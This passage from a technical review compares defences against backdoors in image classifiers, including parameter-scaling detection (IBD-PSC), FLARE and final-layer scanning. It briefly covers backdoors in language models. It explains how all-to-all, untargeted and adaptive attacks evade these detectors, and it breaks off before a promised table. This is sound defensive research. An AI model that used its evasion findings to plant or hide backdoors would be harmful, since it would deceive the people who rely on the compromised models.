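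More amplification doesn't always help either. Under BATT, the share for layer 1 falls from 62.9% at a factor of 5 to 38.8% at 10, then rises to 100% at 100. The one-dimensional example with means at 10 and 7 showed the same pattern.

Hou and colleagues' summary of these results is misleading in two ways. They write that WaNet and BATT need an unreasonably large factor, but this is true only of some layers. At layer 5, a factor of 10 moves only 2.2% of clean images to the target class under BATT, while at layer 15 a factor of 5 moves 99% of them under both attacks. The summary also gives Adap-Patch at layer 1 as its example of a layer where amplification never works, and leaves out BadNets at layer 15. That omission matters more because BadNets is the simplest attack and layer 15 is in the part of the network that the detector normally amplifies.

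The results at the highest factors are also evidence against the theorem. For BadNets at layer 15, the share is 27.4% at a factor of 100, 28.9% at 1,000 and 29.0% at 100,000. The share has almost stopped growing, so it seems unlikely that the theorem fails here only because M is larger than the factors tested. The plateau fits better with Hein and colleagues' theorem, in which the winning class can depend on the input's direction.

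Detection can work even if clean images don't reach the target class. The detector only needs a clean cat to lose the label "cat", whether the new label is "aeroplane" or "frog". Hou and colleagues don't report how many clean images kept their original labels in this test, or what happened to the triggered ones. Their results therefore show that scaling a single layer is an unreliable way to push images into the target class, but not how well a single-layer detector would work.

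The solution was to scale several layers by a small factor each. This is closer to multiplying one layer by 100 than it seems, since scaling ten layers by 1.5 can already multiply the signal by about 26.

### Starting from the first layer, or amplifying all of them

Hou and colleagues also ran the detector in the opposite direction, starting with the first BN layer and adding later ones, and separately tested amplifying every BN layer. The table compares their AUROC scores on CIFAR-10 for these two versions and the normal detector, covering the eleven attacks they tested in all three ways.

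| Attack | From the last layer (normal) | From the first layer | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.961 |
| ISSBA | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.949 |
| IAD | 0.983 | 0.999 | 0.949 |
| PhysicalBA | 0.972 | 0.964 | 0.947 |
| SRA | 0.976 | 0.952 | 0.942 |
| NARCISSUS | 0.939 | 0.941 | 0.992 |
| WaNet | 0.984 | 0.910 | 0.938 |
| Adap-Patch | 0.999 | 0.960 | 0.679 |
| BATT | 0.999 | 0.635 | 0.947 |
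| Blend | 0.998 | 0.678 | 0.664 |
| Label-consistent | 0.980 | 0.450 | 0.224 |
| Average | 0.985 | 0.862 | 0.836 |

The choice of layers hardly matters for the first six attacks. The normal version is better because it never fails badly. However, starting from the first layer gives slightly higher scores on IAD and NARCISSUS, and amplifying all layers gives the best score on NARCISSUS by a clear margin.

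When scaling starts from the first layer, detection fails on Blend (F1 of 0.002), BATT (0.052) and the label-consistent attack (0). WaNet's F1 of 0.639 is also below the 0.7 that Hou and colleagues use to mark a failure, although their text doesn't mention it. WaNet's AUROC of 0.910 suggests that the fixed threshold is the main cause of its low F1.

Hou and colleagues suggest that the triggers in the three failed attacks look much like ordinary features in the early layers, so amplifying those layers can't separate the two. This is plausible for Blend's faint picture and BATT's rotation. It is less convincing for the label-consistent attack, because an early layer should respond to that attack's corner pattern much as it does to the BadNets patch, and BadNets scored 0.997.

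The training labels may be part of a better explanation. A model can fit correctly labelled examples without using the trigger, so it may learn to rely on the trigger less. If so, this failure depends on how strongly the model learned the trigger, not on the depth at which it responds to it. Labels alone can't explain the result, though, because NARCISSUS also keeps correct labels and is easy to detect in all three versions.

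When every layer is amplified, the AUROC for detecting the label-consistent attack is 0.224, far below chance. The amplification has damaged the model's response to the trigger more than its response to ordinary content, which is the opposite of the effect the detector relies on.

The text and the table are inconsistent for this test too. The text lists Blend, the label-consistent attack and WaNet as the failures, but the table shows that detection worked well on WaNet, with an AUROC of 0.938 and an F1 of 0.941. The third failure in the table is Adap-Patch, with an F1 of 0. The text probably names the wrong attack.

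At a fixed factor of 1.5, there is only one way to amplify all the layers, so the test presumably also removed the detector's averaging over five copies with different numbers of amplified layers. Some of the decline could come from that. But *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (2026) reports a similar result for a very different kind of model, an image generator, where scaling all layers separated clean from triggered inputs less well than scaling a chosen subset.

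### Shrinking the parameters

In tests of the detector's settings, scaling factors below 1 made detection much worse. Hou and colleagues expected this from their theorem, which applies to large features.

This is weak support for the theorem, though. Multiplying the parameters of the last four or eight hidden layers by 0.9 made the final features smaller in the clean model as well as in the backdoored ones. The effect therefore doesn't depend on a backdoor and can't be used to locate one.

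### Exposing a backdoor is not the same as locating it

Suppose one channel in the second layer responds to the trigger patch, and the later layers only pass its signal on to the "aeroplane" logit. Amplifying the last ten layers strengthens that signal, so the detector works even though the channel that responds to the trigger lies outside the amplified layers.

Amplifying an early layer is just as hard to interpret. The stored statistics of later BN layers don't cancel the amplification, so every later layer receives an input outside its usual range. Amplifying layer 1 therefore affects much more of the network than amplifying layer 20.

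In SRA, the attacker replaces a narrow part of the network with the backdoor, so the backdoor's location is known. The detector scores 0.976 from the last layer, 0.952 from the first and 0.942 with all layers amplified, but these scores do not show which part the attacker replaced.

Knowing which layers expose the trigger is enough to build a filter. Finding where the model stores the backdoor requires a different kind of experiment, such as removing a component to see whether the attack stops, or freezing one while the backdoor forms.

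### Backdoor neurons and channels

Earlier defences for convolutional networks tried to find the individual neurons or channels that contain the backdoor and prune them. One approach perturbs the weights slightly and removes the neurons whose perturbation most easily causes errors on clean images. It assumes that a small perturbation can activate neurons that the backdoor uses.

Another approach removes channels with an unusually large Lipschitz constant, which is a limit on how much the output can change for a given change in the input. In a simplified channel with convolution weights *w*, followed by BN, a change of size *d* in the input changes the output by at most

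(|γ| / σ) · ‖w‖ · d

With γ = 0.8, σ = 2 and ‖w‖ = 3, a channel's constant is 1.2. A trigger that is small in the image but has a large effect on the prediction needs channels that magnify it, so the defender looks for channels with unusually large constants. This directly assumes that strong parameters carry the trigger. IBD-PSC multiplies γ by 1.5 in every channel of a chosen layer, which raises all of that layer's constants by half and keeps their order. It therefore uses the strong channels without identifying them.

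Such methods find the right neurons more reliably on some datasets than on others. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) identifies the neurons whose activity changes most when a trigger is present, then checks how many of them each defence would have selected. The pruning method RNP found many of these neurons on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB but few on Tiny ImageNet.

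A backdoor may also have no separate neurons. *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* argues that pruning works poorly against attacks with several target classes, because the model must first recognise the original class, much as it does for clean images.

### Marks in the final layer

A backdoor can also be detectable in the layer that produces the logits. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents DFBScanner, which uses only the parameters of this layer and needs no images. It checks whether a model has a backdoor and doesn't examine individual inputs.

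The final layer computes the logit of class *c* as w_c · f + b_c, where *f* is the feature from the previous layers. If a trigger shifts the feature by δ, the target class *t* beats another class *c* when

(w_t − w_c) · f + (w_t − w_c) · δ + (b_t − b_c) > 0

The first term is the comparison for the clean image, which usually favours the true class, so the other two must outweigh it. Training can do this by enlarging the target's weights, turning them towards δ or raising its bias. Yu and colleagues found that which of these happens varies between models. In a ResNet-18 with a Blend backdoor, for instance, the target class had the largest bias, but its weights were not clearly larger than those of other classes.

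DFBScanner therefore combines up to 62 indicators, including the size and spread of each class's weights, its bias and the similarity of its weights to those of other classes. It averages the indicators into one score per class and compares the list of scores with the average list for clean models. If the lists differ too much, it reports a backdoor and names the highest-scoring class as the target. Yu and colleagues chose the indicators and thresholds using 160 clean and 864 backdoored models, so the defender needs a large collection of reference models even though the scan itself uses no data.

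The best version caught 97.2% of 1,200 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 0.95% of 210 clean ones, taking about a millisecond per model. On a larger set of 4,320 backdoored and 382 clean models, it caught the same share but flagged 4.2% of the clean ones. On CIFAR-10, it caught every backdoored ResNet-18, but only 80% of backdoored VGG-16 models and 66% of those with a small convolutional architecture. Yu and colleagues think that several fully connected layers at the end of a network weaken the mark a backdoor leaves.

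Even in large networks, a backdoor leaves a complex mark. On CIFAR-10, the best single indicator identified the target class in only 67.3% of cases. The size of the target class's weights was among the most useful indicators for most models, which conflicts with the smaller target-class weights that Gu, Javidi and colleagues found on CIFAR-10. Differences in architecture and training could explain the conflict, but neither result justifies a general rule about weight size.

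Yu and colleagues also trained a clean model, froze its final layer and then trained the earlier layers on poisoned data. DFBScanner's detection rate fell to 11.7% on CIFAR-10, where it flagged 6.1% of clean models, and to 2.5% on GTSRB. The attack success rate fell by 9.4 and 7.9 percentage points respectively, and accuracy on clean images by 2.7 and 2.3 points. The backdoor still formed even though the final layer could not change, so a model can store one entirely in its earlier layers. In the formula above, those layers had to produce a δ that already suited the frozen weights.

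### Directions in vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers, called a token. An extra classification token collects information from the others, and the model bases its prediction on this token's final state. Each block of the network adds its output to the tokens, so information from an early block can remain available to all later blocks.

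Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, looked for the trigger in these tokens. They assumed full knowledge of the trigger, so their method is a research tool and not a defence. They gave each twelve-block network pairs of images, one clean and one with the trigger added, and averaged the difference between the two internal states to get the backdoor direction.

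They tested the direction in two ways on 33 models whose backdoors worked at least 90% of the time. Adding it to all the tokens of clean images sent 93.7% of those images to the target class, and subtracting it from triggered images restored the correct label for 53.8%. They then removed the direction, written as a vector *r* of length 1, from the weight matrices that write to the tokens:

W_new = W − r rᵀ W

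For example, if *r* = (0.6, 0.8) and a layer would have written (2, 1), the part along *r* is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Subtracting 2*r* leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component in the backdoor direction.

This edit lowered the average attack success rate from 97.7% to 6.7%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. The main exception was Blend on CIFAR-100, where one model still sent 53.9% of triggered images to the target class. These results are much stronger evidence than an amplification test, because removing the direction stops the attack and leaves the rest of the model almost intact. However, the edit changes the initial embedding and every block, so it shows what the model uses to represent the trigger but not which block stores it.

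Karayalçin and colleagues examined depth further by adding the direction at one block at a time. For fixed triggers such as the BadNets patch, adding it to all tokens worked from the earliest blocks. When they changed only the classification token, the effect generally appeared suddenly, within two or three blocks, and it appeared earlier for WaNet, ISSBA and BPP than for fixed triggers. With ISSBA, it began around the fifth or sixth of the twelve blocks on all three datasets.

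This ordering is hard to reconcile with the idea that elaborate triggers appear especially deep in a network. Karayalçin and colleagues suggest that each token can detect a subtle disturbance spread over the whole image, whereas recognising a fixed pattern depends on position. The single-layer tests on ResNet-18 found the reverse order. Scaling by a factor of 5 moved clean images to the target class most effectively at layer 1 for BadNets and at layer 15 for WaNet. The two experiments measure different things in different architectures, so neither refutes the other, but a defender can't assume that a type of trigger has the same typical depth in every network.

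The type of trigger also affects what a defender can find in the weights. Karayalçin and colleagues compared the weights of the early blocks with the classifier's weights for each class, on the theory that a backdoor creates a shortcut between them. The comparison easily detected WaNet and BPP, was borderline on ISSBA, and failed on patch triggers. The researchers also note that older methods based on Lipschitz constants don't transfer directly to vision transformers.

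### Evidence from language models

Studies of language models often find that the difference between triggered and ordinary inputs grows with depth. In *Llama-2-7B-Chat*, harmful prompts with a trigger had begun to resemble harmless ones by layers 11 and 21, according to *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026). *Plato's Form* (2026) computes a backdoor score for each layer. The score rises with depth and jumps at one layer, and the defence leaves the layers below that point unchanged and repairs those above it.

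These measurements show where the difference becomes visible, but experiments that change the weights don't place the backdoor in one part of the network. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) studies backdoors that become active when someone compresses a model by storing its weights less precisely. In Gemma-2B, which has eighteen blocks, correcting only the first six, only the middle six or only the last six weakened the backdoor. *FLARE* also found that the layer at which triggered images stand out varies between attacks on image classifiers. A trigger may therefore be easiest to see late in a network even when much earlier layers help to produce its effect.

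## Attacks with several target classes or none

Hou and colleagues tested IBD-PSC on thirteen attacks, all of which make the model assign triggered images to a single target class. Some of the same researchers later tested it on all-to-all and untargeted attacks in *FLARE*, a paper on cleaning training data, and it missed most of the triggered images.

### Why amplification should fail here

In an all-to-one attack, the patch alone decides the label. In an all-to-all attack, the model has to label a patched cat differently from a patched dog, so it must recognise the animal as well as the patch. Amplification disrupts the features a model uses to recognise a clean cat, so it should also disrupt the prediction for a patched one.

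The table below extends the earlier invented example with three classes. In it, an all-to-all backdoor relabels cats as dogs, dogs as aeroplanes and aeroplanes as cats, by passing each class's score to the next class.

| Input | Logits before (cat, dog, aeroplane) | Label and confidence | Logits after | Confidence in the same label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean cat | 4, 2, 0 | cat, 0.87 | 9.5, 10, 0 | 0.38 |
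| Triggered cat, all-to-one | 4, 2, 8 | aeroplane, 0.98 | 9.5, 10, 40 | 1.00 |
| Triggered cat, all-to-all | 0, 4, 2 | dog, 0.87 | 0, 9.5, 10 | 0.38 |
| Triggered cat, untargeted | 1.0, 1.2, 1.1 | dog, 0.37 | 4, 5, 6 | 0.24 |

Under the all-to-all attack, the triggered cat has the same two confidences as the clean one, so no threshold can separate the two inputs. A real network may not transfer the scores exactly, but its output still depends on which class it recognises.

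An attacker can also choose an intermediate number of targets, for example by sending five classes to one target and the other five to another. Suppose amplification makes the model mistake the cat for one of the other nine CIFAR-10 classes at random. The triggered label stays the same if the mistaken class has the same target as "cat". The probability of this is 1 with one target, 4/9 with two groups of five classes, 1/9 with five pairs, and 0 with ten separate targets. On this reasoning, detection should get worse gradually as the number of targets grows.

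In an untargeted attack, the poisoned images have random labels, so neither the trigger nor the picture predicts the label. A model that learns the general pattern can only spread its probability over the classes, as in the last row of the table. A model that memorises the poisoned images one by one has to use details peculiar to each, and amplification probably disrupts those too. The theorem behind IBD-PSC requires a single class that attracts triggered inputs. Neither case provides one, and few inputs should reach a PSC value of 0.9.

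### What happens to triggered images under perturbation

Hou's group checked this on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. They perturbed either the pixels or the model's weights and measured how far confidence in the original label fell. With all-to-one BadNets, the fall was very different for clean and triggered images. With all-to-all BadNets, untargeted BadNets and all-to-all WaNet, confidence fell nearly to zero for both.

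Two other observations in *FLARE* suggest that these backdoors depend on ordinary features. *FLARE* tracked BadNets and WaNet in all three modes over the first ten epochs of training. The all-to-one attacks quickly approached a 100% success rate. The success rates of the all-to-all attacks stayed below the model's accuracy on clean images, as expected if the model must learn the classes before it can learn to swap them. The success rates of the untargeted attacks were close to 0%.

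They also used Grad-CAM, which draws a heat map of the parts of an image that contributed most to a prediction. For all-to-one BadNets, the highlighted area was small and surrounded the patch. For the other attacks, it shifted to the rest of the image and was larger than on the corresponding clean image.

The group then used t-SNE maps of 2,000 training images to look for the layer at which triggered and clean images separate. Under all-to-all BadNets, the two separated clearly at layers 6 and 10 but mixed in deeper layers. This is probably because, for example, a cat image with the trigger patch that the model labels "dog" ends up among the real dog images. Under untargeted BadNets, they also separated in the shallow and middle layers. Under all-to-all WaNet, most layers showed no clear separation.

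A detector that amplifies the last ten or so layers is therefore poorly suited to finding an all-to-all patch. However, the best layer also depends on what the detector measures. *Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks* (2023) compares the directions of gradients, which show how small changes in a layer's values would affect the output. It reports that triggered and clean images usually separate better in the deeper layers, and that its method can identify the target classes of all-to-all attacks. These layers may still contain information about the trigger that a map of their raw values doesn't show.

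### Detection rates in each mode

Hou's group ran IBD-PSC on CIFAR-10 training sets in which 10% of the images were poisoned. Each table cell gives the share of triggered images that IBD-PSC detected, then the share of clean images that it wrongly flagged.

| Attack | All-to-one | All-to-all | Untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% / 5.7% | 7.6% / 5.8% | 7.1% / 7.3% |
| Blend | 100% / 3.8% | 12.8% / 3.4% | 8.8% / 10.1% |
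| Trojan | 100% / 8.0% | 26.2% / 5.2% | 3.0% / 0.2% |
| IAD | 100% / 9.6% | 35.0% / 0.7% | 8.3% / 3.7% |
| WaNet | 99.98% / 8.4% | 13.1% / 0.5% | 8.8% / 3.6% |
| ISSBA | 100% / 2.3% | 13.1% / 0.5% | 9.0% / 8.4% |
| SIBA | 100% / 10.0% | 10.4% / 5.3% | 6.4% / 6.5% |

BadNets shows the collapse most clearly. All three columns use the same trigger, dataset and network, and differ only in the labels of the poisoned images. In the untargeted version, the detector is slightly more likely to flag a clean image than a triggered one.

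The all-to-all results are a little better than chance. The detector flagged triggered images more often than clean ones under all seven attacks, and about fifty times as often under IAD. A lower threshold might catch more triggered images but raise more false alarms, and *FLARE* gives no AUROC for these tests. The WaNet and ISSBA results are identical to two decimal places, so one is probably a copying error.

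These figures come from images the model was trained on. If anything, this should favour the detector, because a model fits its training images more closely than new ones. A filter for new inputs would presumably do no better.

On Tiny ImageNet, IBD-PSC caught at most 0.15% of triggered images in either mode. The all-to-all result matters less here because those attacks succeeded on only 23% to 49% of test images, compared with 56% to 93% on CIFAR-10.

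Deleting the training images that IBD-PSC flagged and then retraining the model didn't remove these backdoors. On CIFAR-10, the all-to-all attacks still succeeded on 53% to 91% of triggered images, and the untargeted attacks on 73% to 91%.

### How FLARE collects unusual values from every layer

FLARE looks for images that produce similar unusual values inside the network, rather than relying on stable predictions. The defender needs the suspect training set and enough computing power to train a model on it, but no clean images.

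1. Train a model on the suspect data in the usual way.
2. Pass every training image through the model and record the values that enter each BN layer.
3. Use the layer's stored mean μ and standard deviation σ to convert each value *a* into its density under a bell curve:

   density(a) = exp(−(a − μ)² / (2σ²)) / √(2πσ²)

4. Keep the lowest density in each channel, and join these numbers from all layers into one list for the image.
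5. Compress the lists with UMAP, an algorithm that keeps similar items close together, and divide the images into two clusters.
6. Treat the more stable cluster as triggered.

The channel from the introduction, with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, shows what the conversion does. A value of 5 has a density of 0.20 and a value of 7 has 0.12. Values of 13 and −3 are both four standard deviations from the mean, and both have a density of about 0.00007. The lowest density therefore picks out the most unusual value in the channel, whether it is high or low. (The published formula omits the square on a − μ, without which low values would get the highest results.)

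If the defender uses all twenty BN layers of ResNet-18, each image yields 4,800 numbers, one per channel. When Hou's group kept only one number per layer, the detection rate fell from 100% to 89.6% for all-to-all BadNets and from nearly 100% to 88.3% for all-to-one ISSBA.

The clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, gradually raises the density that a group of images must have to count as one cluster, so tighter clusters last longer before splitting. FLARE defines a cluster's stability as the difference between the density level at which it first appears and the level at which it splits. For example, if two clusters appear at 0.10 and one splits at 0.60 and the other at 0.18, their stabilities are 0.50 and 0.08. FLARE treats the more stable cluster as triggered, on the reasoning that triggered images share the effects of the trigger while clean images vary much more.

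Clean images of one class can also form a tight cluster, especially in the last layers, where the network separates the classes. FLARE therefore removes layers from the lists one at a time, starting with the last, until the larger cluster is stable enough to suggest that the clean images have come together. In one test, skipping this step raised the false positive rate from 0% to 20.2%. IBD-PSC does the opposite, using the last layer first and then working backwards.

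### What FLARE achieves

The next table gives average results on CIFAR-10 for eight all-to-one, seven all-to-all and seven untargeted attacks. As before, each cell gives the share of triggered images caught and the share of clean images wrongly flagged.

| Detector | All-to-one | All-to-all | Untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCALE-UP | 89.4% / 22.0% | 20.1% / 23.1% | 9.2% / 22.6% |
| MSPC | 93.8% / 13.8% | 12.7% / 15.0% | 10.3% / 12.8% |
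| IBD-PSC | 100% / 6.0% | 16.9% / 3.1% | 7.3% / 5.7% |
| FLARE | 99.8% / 0.0% | 99.3% / 0.0% | 96.6% / 0.0% |

All three scaling methods fail on the same attacks, so the problem is their reliance on stable predictions, not whether they scale pixels or parameters. SCALE-UP and MSPC even flag clean images more often than triggered ones in both harder modes.

FLARE's lowest detection rate was 80.5%, against untargeted WaNet. It left nearly 1,000 of the 5,000 triggered images in the training set, but the retrained model had an attack success rate of only 1.8%. The all-to-all attacks succeeded on 0.8% to 7.3% of triggered images after cleaning and retraining.

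After the cleaning, the untargeted Blend and SIBA attacks had success rates of 63.6% and 52.2%, but their triggers had similar rates, 69.6% and 51.0%, on a model trained without poisoned images. The rates after cleaning are therefore not evidence that the backdoors survived. Any wrong label presumably counts as a success for an untargeted attack, and these triggers alter the image enough to cause many errors without a backdoor. Success rates for untargeted attacks mean little unless they are compared with the rates on a clean model.

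FLARE also wrongly flags clean images in some settings. Its stability threshold is 0.02 by default, and results were good from 0.01 to 0.03, but at 0.04 it flagged 33.9% of clean images under the label-consistent attack. With VGG-19, an older image network, it flagged 9.9% of clean images under untargeted BadNets. FLARE also always labels one of its two clusters as triggered, even if the data contain no triggers. On clean data, it flagged only 0.01% of images in CIFAR-10 but 2.9% in Tiny ImageNet, where IBD-PSC flagged 0.05%.

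FLARE adds little computation for a defender who was going to train a model anyway. Training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 took 1,365 seconds, and extracting and clustering the features took another 180. But FLARE needs a whole training set, so it can't replace IBD-PSC for filtering inputs to a model that is already trained.

### More targets make a backdoor harder to plant

*Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* found that predictions were stable when an attack had one target class, but not when it had as few as two. With multiple target classes, accuracy on triggered images fell rapidly as the researchers amplified more BN layers.

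In the same paper, the researchers used IBD-PSC to pick out 1% of the training images and then made the model unlearn them, so the attack success rates they report don't measure the detector as an input filter. Since 5% of the training set was poisoned, they could select at most a fifth of the triggered images. After unlearning, the attack success rate averaged 5.9% with two targets, 43.0% with five, 51.6% with eight and 72.5% with ten. These averages are rough, because the standard deviation over five runs was about 35 percentage points with five or eight targets. The trend still fits the argument that detection gets gradually worse as targets are added.

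Attacks with more target classes succeed less often. When the researchers poisoned only 0.2% of CIFAR-10, or 100 images, an attack with one target succeeded on 87.8% of triggered images. The rate fell to 50.7% with five targets and 43.8% with ten. *FLARE* found a smaller gap at a poisoning rate of 10%, where the all-to-one attacks succeeded at least 97.8% of the time and the all-to-all attacks at most 93.2%. Lower success rates may explain why most defences ignore attacks with several targets, but they are a weak reason to do so, since an attacker who controls enough of the data can still reach 90%.

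All-to-all backdoors also seem easier to remove. Hou's group tried fine-pruning, which removes neurons that are inactive on clean images, and neural attention distillation. On CIFAR-10, fine-pruning reduced the success rate of every all-to-all attack to between 5% and 9%, but left all-to-one SIBA at 90.6% and all-to-one IAD at 78.7%. Distillation reduced the all-to-all success rates to between 2% and 6%. Both methods lowered accuracy on clean images from about 93% to, in most cases, between 80% and 87%.

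*Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* had less success with pruning. With ten targets and low poisoning rates, ordinary attacks still succeeded on 23% to 45% of triggered images after pruning. The experiments pruned a fifth of the channels in a single layer, which may have been too few.

A defender can also check the whole model before using it. Many such checks look for one class that differs from the others, but *MM-BD* (2022) points out that this can't work if every class is a target, because no normal class remains for comparison. A threshold based on outside knowledge avoids this problem. Yu and colleagues report that their final-layer scanner accurately identifies all-to-all backdoors, because every class looks abnormal compared with those of clean models. The repair method in *MM-BD* reduced the average success rate of ten all-to-all attacks to 1.7%,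 with 89.3% accuracy on clean images. For a defender who suspects several targets, scanning and repairing the model is therefore a better option than filtering inputs by parameter scaling.

### Several triggers with one target each

An attacker can also target several classes by giving each one its own trigger, for example patches of different brightness. This amounts to several all-to-one attacks in one model, because each trigger still determines its label regardless of the rest of the image. IBD-PSC should therefore keep working, and the unlearning experiment supports this. The attack success rate after defence stayed below 40% with two, five, eight or ten such triggers, whereas with a single trigger for all targets it was that low only for two targets.

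The result was different for a larger attack in *IU*, where Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) planted nearly invisible triggers in models trained on ImageNet, one for each of its 1,000 classes.

| Share of training images poisoned | Poisoned images per class | Attack success rate | AUROC of IBD-PSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16% | 2 | 72.0% | 0.27 |
| 0.39% | 5 | 85.8% | 0.75 |
| 0.62% | 8 | 93.8% | 0.65 |

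The detector's F1 score never exceeded 0.05. At the lowest poisoning rate, it usually ranked clean images as more suspicious than triggered ones.

The model may not overlearn a trigger that it has seen on only a few images. In the experiment with up to ten triggers, each trigger had at least 250 poisoned images if the attacker divided them equally. The detector's settings may also be unsuitable for so many classes. The ImageNet models already misclassified about 30% of clean images, so the search for *k* may stop too early, as it may with unbalanced classes. Lin and colleagues tested neither explanation. Because they ran IBD-PSC only at these low poisoning rates, it is unclear whether it failed because there were many triggers or because each had few examples.

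## Attackers who know the defence and backdoors that leave a weak mark

All-to-all and untargeted attacks get past parameter scaling only because they make the label depend on ordinary features. An attacker who knows how the buyer will check a model can go further and train it to pass that check. Security researchers call this an adaptive attack.

### Training a model to pass the check

Hou and colleagues assumed an attacker who controls training and knows exactly how IBD-PSC works. They tried two attack designs on CIFAR-10, each with BadNets, WaNet and BATT. Both changed how the model behaves when its parameters are amplified: one trained it to keep classifying clean images correctly, and the other trained it to be less confident about triggered images.

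The first design mostly failed to evade the detector. Hou and colleagues varied the training weight on evasion from 80% to 1%, and the detector's AUROC stayed above 0.93 in eleven of the twelve tests. In the other test, WaNet at a weight of 1%, AUROC was 0.819, compared with 0.984 for an ordinary WaNet model. The table shows the results for the heaviest and lightest weights.

| Attack | Weight on evasion | Clean accuracy | Attack success | AUROC |
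|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 80% | 77.5% | 99.2% | 0.992 |
| BadNets | 1% | 89.1% | 99.6% | 0.996 |
| WaNet | 80% | 90.6% | 94.8% | 0.947 |
| WaNet | 1% | 87.9% | 81.3% | 0.819 |
| BATT | 80% | 85.1% | 98.6% | 0.986 |
| BATT | 1% | 83.1% | 98.1% | 0.979 |

The second design did somewhat better. AUROC fell to about 0.87 for BadNets in two settings and to 0.887 for WaNet in one, while the other three published scores were at least 0.985. Hou and colleagues give no detection scores for three more models, apparently because their clean accuracy was too low. One of these, a BadNets model, had a clean accuracy of 10.1%, no better than guessing among ten classes.

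Both designs lowered the model's accuracy on clean images below the 94.4% of a model without a backdoor. Hou and colleagues argue that this makes the attack easier to notice. That is true of a model with 77.5% accuracy, but less so of one with 89.1%. On 100 clean images, a normal model would get about 94 right, give or take two, and the 89.1% model about 89, give or take three, so a buyer with so few images could easily miss the difference.

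The kind of error is a better clue. Under the second design, the BadNets model assigned 99.6% of the clean images it got wrong to the target class, compared with 14.7% for an ordinary BadNets model. If a model gets 17 of 100 clean images wrong and calls nearly all of those 17 aeroplanes, the buyer has good reason to suspect a backdoor.

### Why the detector held up

Hou and colleagues attribute the defence's success against a model trained to evade it to the search that chooses how many layers to amplify. The defender runs this search on the finished model, so its result depends on whatever the attacker did in training. The search stopped at ten layers on an ordinary backdoored model and at fifteen on the one trained to evade detection. The amplification therefore reached earlier layers that the attacker had not shaped, and the amplified copies of the model changed their predictions on clean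 images as usual.

This is a good explanation for the first design, which keeps clean images correctly classified, so the error rate passes 60% later. It is less convincing for the second, which changes how the model treats triggered images and has no obvious effect on the search. Hou and colleagues give the same explanation for the second design but don't report how many layers the search chose.

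The search also has room for only one more step, because when it starts from fifteen, the five copies already amplify 15 to 19 of the network's 20 BN layers. Hou and colleagues did not test an attacker who expects the search to move.

### How much the tests prove

The lowest WaNet score came where evasion had the least weight in training, which is odd if evasion caused it. The attack's lower success rate may be the cause instead. Across the two designs, 16 tests have both an AUROC and an attack success rate, and in 15 of them the two differ by no more than 0.01. The WaNet model with an AUROC of 0.819 had a success rate of 81.3%, and a BadNets model with an AUROC of 0.877 had a success rate of 88.7%.

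The low scores may therefore come from triggered images on which the backdoor didn't work. But if those images had scored like typical clean images, the WaNet AUROC would have been about 0.91, so to bring it down to 0.819 they must have scored below almost every clean image. Hou and colleagues don't comment on the match, and a copying error is also possible. Either way, the 0.819 is poor evidence that an informed attacker can evade the detector.

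The good scores are not strong evidence either. The people who designed the defence also tested it, using three attacks, one dataset and one network design, and they report no repeated runs. An opponent would have more reason than they did to keep looking for an attack that defeats the defence.

They still did more than many others. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that only about 58% considered an adaptive attacker. Their recommendations give a fair idea of what a stronger test of IBD-PSC would include:

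- Attacks that hide in different places: in the image, in the model's internal features and in its parameters. Only nine of the 183 papers measured how well their attacks were hidden.
- Easy attacks as well as worst cases, because a defence that survives a hard attack can fail on a simple one. One method they tested left BadNets with a success rate of 93.8%.
- Repeated runs. When they ran BadNets ten times on CIFAR-100, the success rate after defence fluctuated strongly for more than half of the defences.
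- Several datasets and network designs. Over 73% of the defences relied on CIFAR-10 or the handwritten digits of MNIST, and about 20% used the full ImageNet with its 1,000 classes.

An independent group should also test IBD-PSC, including against an attacker who plans for the layer search, and report the detection rate at a very low false positive rate.

Abad and colleagues retested SCALE-UP with its default settings but did not retest IBD-PSC. On CIFAR-100, averaged over several attacks and networks, the attacks still succeeded 48.6% of the time with 0.5% of the data poisoned and 84.3% with 20% poisoned. The detector may perform better with careful tuning.

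### Backdoors without prominent parameters

IBD-PSC relies on strong learned parameters carrying the trigger's signal. In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, Xu, Koffas and colleagues (2025) found that both pixel scaling and parameter scaling missed backdoors that lack such parameters. In a small test reported in *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification*, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2024) found that pixel scaling also failed on a backdoor built into the model's architecture. They did not test parameter scaling.

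The defender needs to measure something else to solve this problem, because the signal that the detector amplifies is missing. A different threshold or more clean images would not help.

### Following an input through every layer

One alternative is to track how the network represents an input at each layer. If the network labels an image of a ship with a trigger patch "aeroplane", the image probably resembles other ships in the early layers and aeroplanes only later, whereas a real aeroplane should resemble other aeroplanes throughout.

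TED, short for topological evolution dynamics, measures this with clean reference images. At each layer, it sorts these images by distance from the input and records the position of the first one in the predicted class. Over four layers, a real aeroplane might give the positions 1, 2, 1 and 1, and the patched ship 9, 14, 5 and 1. Both end at 1, but the ship's earlier positions are unusual. TED learns the normal sequences from clean images and flags inputs that don't fit them.

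Adap-Patch and Adaptive-Blend weaken this method by making triggered images resemble clean ones inside the network. *TED-LaST* (Mo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) identifies two weaknesses in TED. TED uses a single definition of "normal" for all classes, which is broad enough to include many triggered images. It also gives every layer the same weight, so uninformative layers obscure small but persistent deviations.

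Their version, TED-LaST, trains a separate detector for each class and gives more weight to the layers where that class is more distinct from the others. The table gives F1 scores on equal numbers of triggered and clean images.

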